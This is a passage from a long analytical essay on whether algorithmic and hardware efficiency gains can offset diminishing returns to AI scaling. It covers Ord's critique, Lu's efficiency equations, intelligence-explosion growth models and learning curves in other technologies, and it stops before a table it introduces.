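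To compare this with pretraining, Ord used two earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Doubling the orders of magnitude for reinforcement learning means that it needs a million times more compute to match the jump between successive GPT models. Developers could afford the first millionfold increase because they started from almost nothing. If a tenfold increase takes reinforcement learning from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, the total training bill rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. A chart at xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached this point, and Ord expected one more tenfold increase at other developers to be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

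Ord also tried to work out where the gains of the first reasoning models came from. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he took to be its base. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it produced, and measured how far the base model fell below that line. That gap is what reinforcement learning adds at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

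| Benchmark | Points from reinforcement learning at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The percentages come from one pair of models, and the split is less clean than they imply, because the base model could not have made good use of such long reasoning without the extra training. The split matters because users pay for longer reasoning every time they run the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord found moderate evidence that agents' cost per hour of equivalent human work rises with the length of the task. On the longest tasks o3 could manage, that cost reached about $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. He warned that the sample was small and that the OpenAI prices might be too high.

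The most detailed reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs and that extra inference is often more cost-effective, at least on tasks a model can already solve. But it is cautious about the factor of 10,000, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on unlabelled axes. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. And the price of reaching a given level of capability has been falling quickly, so a high cost per use may not last. Given the first two objections, Ord's ratio is more a description of 2024 methods than a law, and extrapolating it over another factor of a million would be risky.

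### What Ord concedes, and the evidence of 2026

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord calls AI's progress over time impressive, though not its progress per unit of resources. He grants that the real-world effects of AI may scale much better than the technical measures. If a slightly more accurate model can do far more valuable work, each training run could earn enough to pay for the next, until power, chips or data ran short. Investors would then be right to accept terrible returns in accuracy. He also allows that AI might become good enough to improve its own algorithms, or that someone might find a design that learns far more efficiently, as the human brain does.

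Ord was less impressed by the evidence that value keeps up with compute. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), a reader pointed to OpenAI's charts, which showed its compute and revenue each roughly tripling every year. Ord doubted that the growth in compute had caused the growth in revenue, because revenue would have had to rise in exact proportion to compute despite changes in training methods, competition and a shrinking pool of new customers. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

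Ord's forecast in that discussion is milder than the essays might suggest. He expects the contribution of compute scaling to AI progress to fall by about half, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027. If that means half of compute's logarithmic contribution, overall progress would continue at about 72% of its earlier pace, based on his 2025 growth rates, though he said the change was hard to reduce to a single factor. He also said new kinds of scaling could take over from old ones, each following its own S-curve, as happened under Moore's law. *Broad Timelines*, another of his 2026 essays, gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years.

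The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 partly support Ord's account of the past. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a decline of about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as steep. The steeper decline counts against Ord's statement in February 2026 that adding compute to pretraining was becoming less effective. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

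Another explanation would support Ord's view better. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on compute. Such a burst would not repeat at the same speed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as proof that pretraining still works, but would like to see them plotted against training compute. OpenAI plotted them only against time, whereas Ord's claim is about how much compute each improvement takes.

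## The view that efficiency gains keep pace

People who expect efficiency gains to keep pace mostly accept the scaling laws that Ord describes. They disagree with him about how far cheaper compute and better algorithms can offset the diminishing returns, and they point out that computing has faced a similar problem before.

### Returns that always diminished

In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner wrote on the site Econlib that language models faced severe diminishing returns to data. He argued that someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics books knows quite a lot of economics, and that a hundred more would probably not even double that knowledge. Bloomberg had just reported that a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes.

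The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that AI researchers had known about these diminishing returns all along, had measured them, and used the resulting power laws to design their models. Gwern added that computing in general had also shown diminishing returns. The moon landings took less computing power than a browser now uses to animate the icon in a tab, yet computers matter far more today, which Gwern attributed to Moore's law continuing even as the returns diminished.

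If so, a flattening curve is expected. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern suggests that "diminishing returns" should mean doing worse than the known power laws predict. The rumours about OpenAI's Orion model didn't show whether that had happened. Gwern wrote that subtle gains would be unsurprising if OpenAI had used only ten times GPT-4's compute, because earlier jumps between GPT models had taken around 100 times as much. A model that got the full increase but predicted text no better would have been a much worse sign.

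Gwern also thought Sumner underestimated how much data remained. Researchers who talked about "more data" meant ten times more, and that much existed. Developers had reported training on a few million books, while Google Books held something like a few hundred million.

Gwern's reply shows that diminishing returns are not enough to stop progress. But computing kept improving under Moore's law because costs fell quickly for decades, and the comparison supports continued progress in AI only if costs fall in a similar way again.

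### The logarithmic axis behind Moore's law

Ord explains in Forethought's essay on inference scaling that the usual chart of Moore's law has a logarithmic vertical axis, so exponential progress appears as a straight line and looks merely steady. The AI charts instead use a logarithmic horizontal axis, which has the opposite effect. In Tremlett and Ord's discussion thread, one participant asked, half joking, whether AI scaling was the opposite of Moore's law.

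A reader of Ord's essay had already objected that Moore's law, in effect, has a logarithmic horizontal axis too. The axis shows years, but manufacturers made exponentially more chips as those years passed. Plotting chip costs against cumulative production instead gives a learning curve, which is straight only when both axes are logarithmic. The reader thought exponentially growing demand drove the exponential improvement.

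Transistors, with an exponent b of 0.85, show how large the hidden growth in production is. Each time their cost halves, cumulative production grows 2.26-fold, so the industry has to make 1.26 times as many transistors as in its entire history up to that point. After ten halvings, the cost is about a thousandth of its starting level and cumulative production has grown about 3,500-fold.

Whether these returns count as logarithmic depends on the unit of progress. Computing power per dollar rises as Q^0.85, which is almost in proportion to production and much faster than a logarithm. But if we count progress in halvings of cost, as the Moore's law chart in effect does, each halving takes the same multiple of production. AI scaling looks less unusual when measured this way, though its multiples are much larger. The Chinchilla exponent implies that halving the removable part of the loss takes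 about 90 times as much compute. Comparing the multiples doesn't show which technology has the worse returns, because nobody has a rule for how many halvings of transistor cost are worth one halving of loss.

A learning curve gives the cost of making the same product again, while a scaling law gives the quality of model that a certain amount of compute will produce. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of moving along the scaling law, but they do not change its exponent.

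If growing demand drove Moore's law, AI's efficiency gains may also depend on growing demand. The same reader noted that language models already use a substantial share of the world's chip production, so their share can't keep growing as it has. The reader expected output of AI chips to keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, in line with chip production as a whole. If AI chips follow a learning curve, their cost would then fall more slowly too.

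### Lu's efficiency doublings

Chien-Ping Lu has turned the comparison with Moore's law into an equation. In the model that Lu (2025) presents in *The Race to Efficiency*, a developer uses the same amount of electrical power every year, while the compute it gets from each unit of energy doubles γ times a year:

E(t) = E0 · 2^(γt)

Here E is efficiency and t is time in years. Adding up the compute from the start gives

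C(t) = C0 · [1 + (2^(γt) - 1) / (γ · ln 2)]

where C0 is a year's worth of compute at the starting efficiency. The fraction is the compute added since then, in units of C0. Putting this into a scaling law with exponent κ gives the loss:

L(t) = L0 · [1 + (2^(γt) - 1) / (γ · ln 2)]^(-κ)

After the first few years, the loss falls by a nearly constant percentage each year. That percentage is 6.4% with two doublings a year and Lu's κ of 0.048, which is close to Kaplan's exponent.

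Lu's main example starts with 100,000 AI chips and a loss of 1.0, and the target is a loss of 0.68, at which the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%. This takes about 3,000 times the original compute. Without efficiency gains, the developer would need 3,000 years on the same chips, or 300 million chips for one year. The equation gives these times for different rates of doubling:

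| Efficiency doublings per year (γ) | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 20 |
| 1 | 2× | 11 |
| 2 | 4× | 6.0 |
| 3 | 8× | 4.2 |

Chip gains of 1.49× a year and algorithmic gains of 3× a year amount to about 2.2 doublings, and would reach the target in 5.6 years. With algorithmic gains of 1.5× or 10×, the time becomes 9.7 or 3.3 years. (These figures treat efficiency per dollar as if it were efficiency per unit of energy, which is what Lu uses.)

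The starting budget matters much less than the rate of doubling. In another of Lu's examples, a developer with 10,000 chips and three doublings a year reaches the target in about five years, as does one with 150,000 chips and two doublings a year. But this assumes the small developer can find improvements faster than a rival with fifteen times as many chips for running experiments.

The example is optimistic in two other ways. First, it lets compute accumulate from year to year, as if each new model could build on all the compute used to train its predecessors. If the developer had to train every model from scratch within a year, the top row of the table would read "never". Second, the equation sets no minimum loss. The Chinchilla law's fitted minimum was about 1.7 on its own test text, so a loss of 0.68 on ordinary web text may be unreachable with any amount of compute.

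*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) adds a floor below which loss cannot fall and applies an exponent κ of 0.063 to the removable loss above it. The results are very sensitive to this exponent. If efficiency doubles every two years, halving the removable loss takes 29 years with Lu's exponent and only 10 with Chinchilla's 0.154.

The 2026 paper also explains more fully what C stands for. Lu calls it logical compute: the arithmetic that training would involve if the model used all its parameters for every token and did every calculation at the same numerical precision. Real systems take shortcuts. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and many developers do part of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. Lu leaves C unchanged in such cases and counts the saving as efficiency, together with savings from better chips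 and software. Physical resources then enter through

C = E × P × T

where P is power and T is time, so P × T is the energy used.

By this definition, Lu credits DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, with 17 times the efficiency of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The definition keeps the scaling law the same whatever engineers change, which Lu thinks is why the law has held up across so many chips and model designs. However, a shortcut counts as a full saving only if the resulting model is as good as it would have been without shortcuts. Lu presents this as what engineers aim for. To the extent that they fall short, the 17-fold figure overstates the gain.

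Lu concludes that efficiency has to keep doubling if scaling is to continue, but γ is an input to the equation, which doesn't explain where the doublings come from. Lu acknowledges that AI has no agreed rate. One estimate, for the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition between 2012 and 2019, works out at 0.75 doublings a year. Another, for the cost of running a model of GPT-3.5's quality between late 2022 and late 2024, is 4.1. Lu warns that the two estimates measure different things. "Required" is also a little strong, since developers can scale by spending more, as they have been doing, and efficiency gains become indispensable only once budgets stop growing.

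Lu and Ord therefore largely agree on the mathematics. Both accept a tiny exponent, and in both accounts a constant γ is enough for the weakest sense of "offset" but not for the stronger ones.

### Where the savings go

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, assumes logarithmic returns. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. New ideas and hardware shift this curve, so an improvement that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. He writes that leading AI companies all find improvements of about 1.2× regularly, 2× sometimes, and 10× very occasionally.

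In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms shifted the curve by 1.68× a year, the same rate as Lu's 0.75 doublings. By 2025 he guessed about 4× a year. On his example curve, a fourfold shift gives a developer with a fixed budget a gain of 12 percentage points a year.

Developers have raised their budgets, though. Amodei says they put all the savings into smarter models and then spend more, because a smarter model is worth so much. He told ChinaTalk that spending has grown faster than costs have fallen. Rising training bills are therefore not evidence that efficiency has stalled.

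Amodei used the same reasoning to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was less of a surprise than it seemed. DeepSeek said its training run cost about $6 million. Amodei guessed that costs would have fallen three- or fourfold since the comparable American models, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind them on the curve, so a model eight times cheaper would have been on trend. He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing in the same essay for restricting chip exports to China.

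But Amodei also notes in the essay that DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, and he concludes that its total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies. He explains that companies use the extra chips to develop the ideas behind a model and sometimes to train larger models that aren't ready for release. A $6 million training run could therefore depend on research that cost far more, so the low price of the final run is a poor guide to the cost of continuing to improve algorithms.

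### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, which is the opposite of what we would expect if diminishing returns had been outweighing efficiency gains. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

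| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
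| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most forecasters' but still far too low. He blames this partly on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

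Not every forecast was too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated actual progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%.

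Todd's results are good evidence against a slowdown before late 2026. They are weaker evidence about efficiency, because the forecasts concerned what AI could do and earn, regardless of cost. In a thread with Tremlett that February, Ord pointed out that scores on a benchmark that ignores cost can keep rising because developers spend more on inference. He added that reinforcement learning works only where answers can be checked, so benchmarks have become a poorer guide to untested abilities. Answers are easiest to check in mathematics and programming, where Todd found the largest forecasting errors.

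### A record built on rising budgets

Developers' spending multiplied during the years covered by the recent record. Efficiency gains and growing budgets together have been more than enough to keep AI improving, but the record doesn't show what efficiency gains would do alone. Finding out would require observing the leading companies through several years of flat spending on both research and training, and no such period exists.

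Moore's law doesn't show that efficiency gains can continue without growing revenue. Chip companies kept costs falling while their market grew exponentially, and they put more research effort into each successive doubling. Lu describes Moore's law as an expectation around which the industry organized its investment, at a time when the technology made repeated doublings plausible. An AI industry with the same expectation but without growing revenue would have trouble paying for the doublings.

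Even Lifland and Kokotajlo, who forecast very rapid progress, expect training compute and the human research workforce to grow more slowly in the coming years. They expect progress to slow as a result, not counting any research that AI systems do themselves.

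## The view that AI research makes the gains self-reinforcing

If AI systems can do AI research, progress could stop depending on growing budgets. If better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers find still better algorithms, each gain in efficiency helps produce the next. Progress might then accelerate even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which would more than offset diminishing returns.

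### From Good's machine to growth models

The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

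In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff quantified a similar process. In his example, computing speed at first doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research behind the doublings. After the first doubling the AI thinks twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But the example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, whereas in the chip industry each has taken more than the last.

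Later models allow for this. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, presented an early formal model of AI takeoff. It measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that fully automating AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which better software keeps speeding up progress even if the stock of chips is fixed. Later that year Davidson and Houlden simulated one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their main inputs are the initial speed-up from automation, the return to research, the distance to the limits of software, and the loss of productivity when many researchers work in parallel. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extended the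 analysis to several research sectors and the wider economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026).

### Jones's research equation

These recent models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1-β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, that percentage shrinks as efficiency rises.

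Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's equation has the same form, with experimental compute in place of researchers, so its long-run results apply to researchers too. If the research staff is fixed, efficiency grows only as a power of time. If the staff grows exponentially, efficiency grows at λ/β times the staff's growth rate. λ/β is the return to research, r, which is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research effort brings.

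In Jones's equation, technology can improve exponentially even as ideas get harder to find, because the number of researchers also grows exponentially. According to Cunningham and colleagues, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to sustain steady growth. The same appears to be true of algorithms when AI doesn't help with the research.

### The threshold at r = 1

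Now let AI systems do all the research. Their number depends on K, the inference compute available for running them, and on how efficiently they use it. In the simplest model

L = K · A

so doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · K^λ · A^(1+λ-β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = δ · K^λ · A^(λ-β)

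With K fixed, everything depends on the sign of λ - β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency improves. This is self-sustaining acceleration. If r is exactly 1 the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1 it falls. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ - β, which is a different number but passes 1 at the same point.)

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after automation takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it.

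| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research per doubling, relative to the one before | 2.69× | 2× | 1.70× |
| Time per doubling, relative to the one before | 1.35× | 1× | 0.85× |
| Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 4.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 27 years | 5 years | 2.7 years |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 550 years | 10 years | 3.2 years |

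At r = 1.3, the model would reach infinite efficiency after 3.4 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The model could still describe a long stretch of progress before some limit slows it, much as an exponential describes the early growth of a population.

The threshold is the same as for a self-sustaining learning curve. When λ is 1, efficiency rises as R^r, where R is cumulative research, so the compute needed for a given capability falls as R^(-r). This is Wright's law with b = r. Better algorithms let fixed compute do more research, just as cheaper chips let a fixed budget buy more production. The learning rate is 50% when r is 1, 59% when r is 1.3, and 38% when r is 0.7, which is about the rate for DRAM memory chips.

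The value of λ affects the speed but not the threshold. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.3, each doubling takes 92% rather than 85% as long as the one before, and the time to the mathematical end point grows from 3.4 years to 6.5. This is why Davidson and Houlden need a separate input for researchers working in parallel.

The assumption that L = K · A is weaker than the algebra built on it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that running more AI researchers depends on inference efficiency, whereas most estimates of algorithmic progress measure training efficiency. A method that halves the cost of training may not reduce the cost of running the finished model. But a developer can also use better algorithms to make each AI researcher smarter, so Ord regards the simple model as something of a lower bound on what might happen. He adds that it is generous to call it a model of an intelligence explosion,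 since only the quantity of AI labour explodes.

### Acceleration despite diminishing returns

Returns still diminish in the r = 1.3 column. Each doubling takes 70% more research than the last, and progress accelerates only because the AI workforce grows by 100% in the meantime.

Logarithmic returns to scale don't prevent acceleration either. Each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points, about 3.5 on the ECI if algorithms now improve threefold a year. At r = 1.3, successive doublings take 6, 5.1, 4.4 and 3.7 months. Capability therefore rises much less than efficiency, but still at an increasing rate. Ord points out more generally that if a quantity grows without bound before a certain date, its logarithm does too.

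Full automation alone does not guarantee that progress accelerates. In the r = 0.7 column, AI does all the research, yet each doubling takes longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues criticize Good for leaving out the possibility that problems get harder as machines improve.

Even so, progress with r below 1 could be very fast for a while. Suppose automation immediately makes research ten times as productive. At r = 0.7, the first doubling takes 18 days instead of six months. The pace falls back to its old level after about 16 months, by which time efficiency has doubled nearly eight times, a gain of more than 200-fold. At the old pace, the same gain would have taken almost four years. During those 16 months, it would be hard to distinguish this from the beginning of an explosion.

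With partial automation, r has to be higher for progress to accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two further numbers: the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises 1%, and the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises 1%. The product of all three has to exceed 1. In the simple model, the two added numbers multiply to 1, because doubling efficiency doubles research effort. If doubling efficiency raises total research effort by only 41%, they multiply to 0.5, and r has to exceed 2. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loop is below the threshold for now but getting stronger.

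### Slower loops through chips and revenue

AI can also work on hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* describes three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. AI could design better chips and better machines for making them, or automate the work of building and running more chip factories. More computing power can run more AI researchers, so K is no longer fixed.

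A small extension of the model shows why the loops reinforce each other. Suppose AI does both software research and chip research on a fixed budget, and chip price-performance rises as R^h, where h is the return to chip research. Efficiency still rises as R^r. The number of AI researchers that the budget supports depends on both, so it rises as R^(r+h), and the threshold becomes r + h = 1. With r at 0.7 and h at 0.4, neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could. (This takes λ as 1 and ignores the time it takes to bring new chips into use.)

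That delay is the main weakness of the hardware loops. Researchers can test a change to a training program in hours or weeks. Ord estimates that a new pretraining method takes months and that a successor to EUV lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades. AI might shorten these times considerably, but factories and machines would still have to be built before the gains could feed back into research.

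Forethought nevertheless rates the slower loops as more likely to sustain acceleration. Its subjective estimates of the chance are about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. The high figure for production makes some sense because building a second factory doesn't require new ideas, whereas doubling efficiency a second time does. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy in their review of the economics. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise economic growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone.

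Revenue creates another feedback loop. More capable AI produces more valuable work, and developers spend some of the proceeds on chips and data that make AI more capable still. This doesn't require better algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this loop alone could sustain acceleration if a 1% rise in training compute and data raised economic output by more than 1%. They note that output can mean either GDP or one company's revenue. A company can grow much faster than the economy for some years. But AI developers still pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so their budgets depend on expectations as well as sales.

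Davidson and colleagues combine the technological and economic feedback loops and find that growth becomes explosive when the loops' combined strength exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find. In their simulation, which draws on recent trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and just 5% of the research in other sectors. The most informative result is how little automation is needed outside software. The six-year estimate deserves less weight because outcomes near a threshold are very sensitive to the inputs.

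### Experiments need compute

Researchers have to test ideas for better algorithms by training models, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would have very little compute each. If thinking cannot replace these experiments, the software loop stalls however good the AI researchers become.

How badly the loop stalls depends on how well labour and compute can substitute for each other. Let L be research labour and E be experimental compute, both starting at 1. If research effort equals the square root of L × E, a hundred times the labour on fixed compute brings ten times the effort. The loop can then keep running only if r exceeds 2, because effort rises as the square root of labour. If the two inputs are harder to substitute, and research effort is 2/(1/L + 1/E), a hundred times the labour brings only 1.98 times the effort. Even unlimited labour would just double it, so no value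 of r can keep the acceleration going on fixed compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by looking at how AI companies' use of researchers and experimental compute varied with the relative prices of the two. The results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. One difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, much of the recent growth in experimental compute went into making experiments bigger, and the number of useful experiments rose far less than the compute did.

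Experience at the companies suggests that scale does matter when testing new methods. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that some new methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

Defenders of the software loop reply that better algorithms let some experiments use less compute, since a model of a given capability then takes less compute to train. More capable researchers may also choose their experiments better, or find methods whose performance at large scale they can predict from small tests. Ho adds that much recent progress seems to come from better data, which AI might produce without ever-larger training runs. But he expects strong compute bottlenecks, partly because some improvements depend on scale, so some of the past gains credited to researchers came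 from bigger runs. He leans against an explosion but doesn't rule it out.

An experiment could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The companies could do this survey in a week, and the answers would be more informative than most of the modelling.

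### Work that stays with people

AI may also remain poor at some parts of research, such as judging which questions are worth pursuing. If people still did 10% of the work at their usual speed, research could become at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the other 90% instantly.

The reply is that the unautomated share of the work may keep shrinking. At 99% automation the maximum speed-up is a hundredfold, and at 99.9% it is a thousandfold. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks of this kind don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the last few percent of the work is automated, and progress on the first 90% is a poor guide to how long that will take.

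### Growth spurts

Even a loop above the threshold can run out of easy gains. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the compute, making the part AI can improve a thousand times as efficient nearly halves the total, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Efficiency rises quickly and then levels off unless AI learns to improve the other part.

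Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, optimizing it can at most double its speed. AI is probably best at this type of optimization because a computer can check the result quickly, while testing a new model design is slow and expensive. Early acceleration may therefore come disproportionately from the gains that run out soonest.

Growth spurts can still be large. Ord guessed in his earlier essay that algorithmic efficiency could improve by at least three more orders of magnitude. If three is the limit, the r = 1.3 run would reach it in 2.7 years. The acceleration would then end, but AI would need only a thousandth of the compute for the same work.

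A surge in efficiency might also fail to spread to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Narrow skills could feed back into research and accelerate on their own, while broad skills lagged because nobody had collected the data they needed. Ord likewise doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current methods good at tasks where nobody can reliably score the answers. However, a narrow system might discover a much better general learning method, which would make the distinction irrelevant.

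### The time around the loop

Ord's own objection is that equations like Jones's treat progress as continuous, so that each tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. In reality, a developer has to design, train and deploy a model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", and proves that efficiency cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

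In the r = 1.3 run, the twentieth doubling takes nine days. If training a new model takes at least two months, efficiency would have to double several times with each new model to keep that pace. Ord thinks it more plausible that each generation brings a fairly constant percentage gain. Progress would then accelerate while AI shortened the time between generations, settle into much faster exponential growth once that time could fall no further, and level off as the technology approached its limits.

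This makes an unlimited explosion less likely, but progress could still be very fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the earlier pace. A few years of data would not settle which path AI was on, because self-sustaining acceleration over one range of efficiency could be followed by a stall, a faster exponential or an explosion.

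## What learning curves in other technologies show

AI has only a few years of usable cost data, while economists have decades of records for products such as transistors, solar panels and milk. These records show fairly well how far ahead forecasters can trust a falling cost trend. They are less clear about whether making more of a product makes it cheaper, and how much chip progress would slow on a flat budget depends on that.

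### How well the curves forecast

A formula can fit past costs closely and still forecast badly, so Nagy and colleagues tested several formulas by hindcasting. They assembled cost and production data for 62 technologies, fitted each formula to the data up to a chosen past year, and compared its forecasts with the actual costs in later years. Repeating this for every usable year produced 37,745 forecast errors across five formulas.

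Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The typical error for all five formulas was about 10% one year ahead. Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend in which the error grew to a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so the choice of formula made little difference.

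One of the less accurate formulas made cost depend only on the current year's output, which would be right if economies of scale explained all changes in cost. Its short-range forecasts were slightly worse than the others', so cumulative production seems to contain some information that yearly output lacks. Nagy and colleagues also tried Nordhaus's formula, which combines cumulative production with time. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they left it out of the comparison. Steady growth in production makes it hard to separate the effect of cumulative production from that of time, and misjudging how much each contributes can make the forecast inaccurate.

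In a similar comparison across 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, even though they used the true figures for future production in the Wright's law forecasts. A real forecaster would have to guess those figures. The two laws' errors also tended to be similar in size and direction. If the industry keeps growing as before, a simple time trend like Moore's law predicts the cost in a given year about as well as Wright's law.

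Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the range around such a trend should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

ln c(t+1) = ln c(t) - m + shock

Here m is the average yearly rate of decline, as in Moore's law, and the shock is a random number with standard deviation K. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a bad year does lasting damage. (With an ordinary fitted line, the forecaster assumes that costs will return to the line.) If a forecaster estimates m from n years of changes and looks T years ahead, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

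K² · (T + T²/n)

The T term comes from accumulated shocks, and the T²/n term comes from small errors in the estimated drift. The second term becomes larger than the first once the forecast period is longer than the historical record.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but they were about twice as large as it predicts because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to cluster together. Adjusting for this clustering made the formula fit the data. Beyond about eleven years, costs tended to fall a little less than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test this.

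They also found that the fastest-improving technologies were the most volatile. On average K was about 0.02 + 0.76m, so a fast-moving technology's yearly shocks are typically about three quarters as large as its yearly progress. The table applies the corrected formula to four of their technologies, assuming ten years of data and a ten-year forecast.
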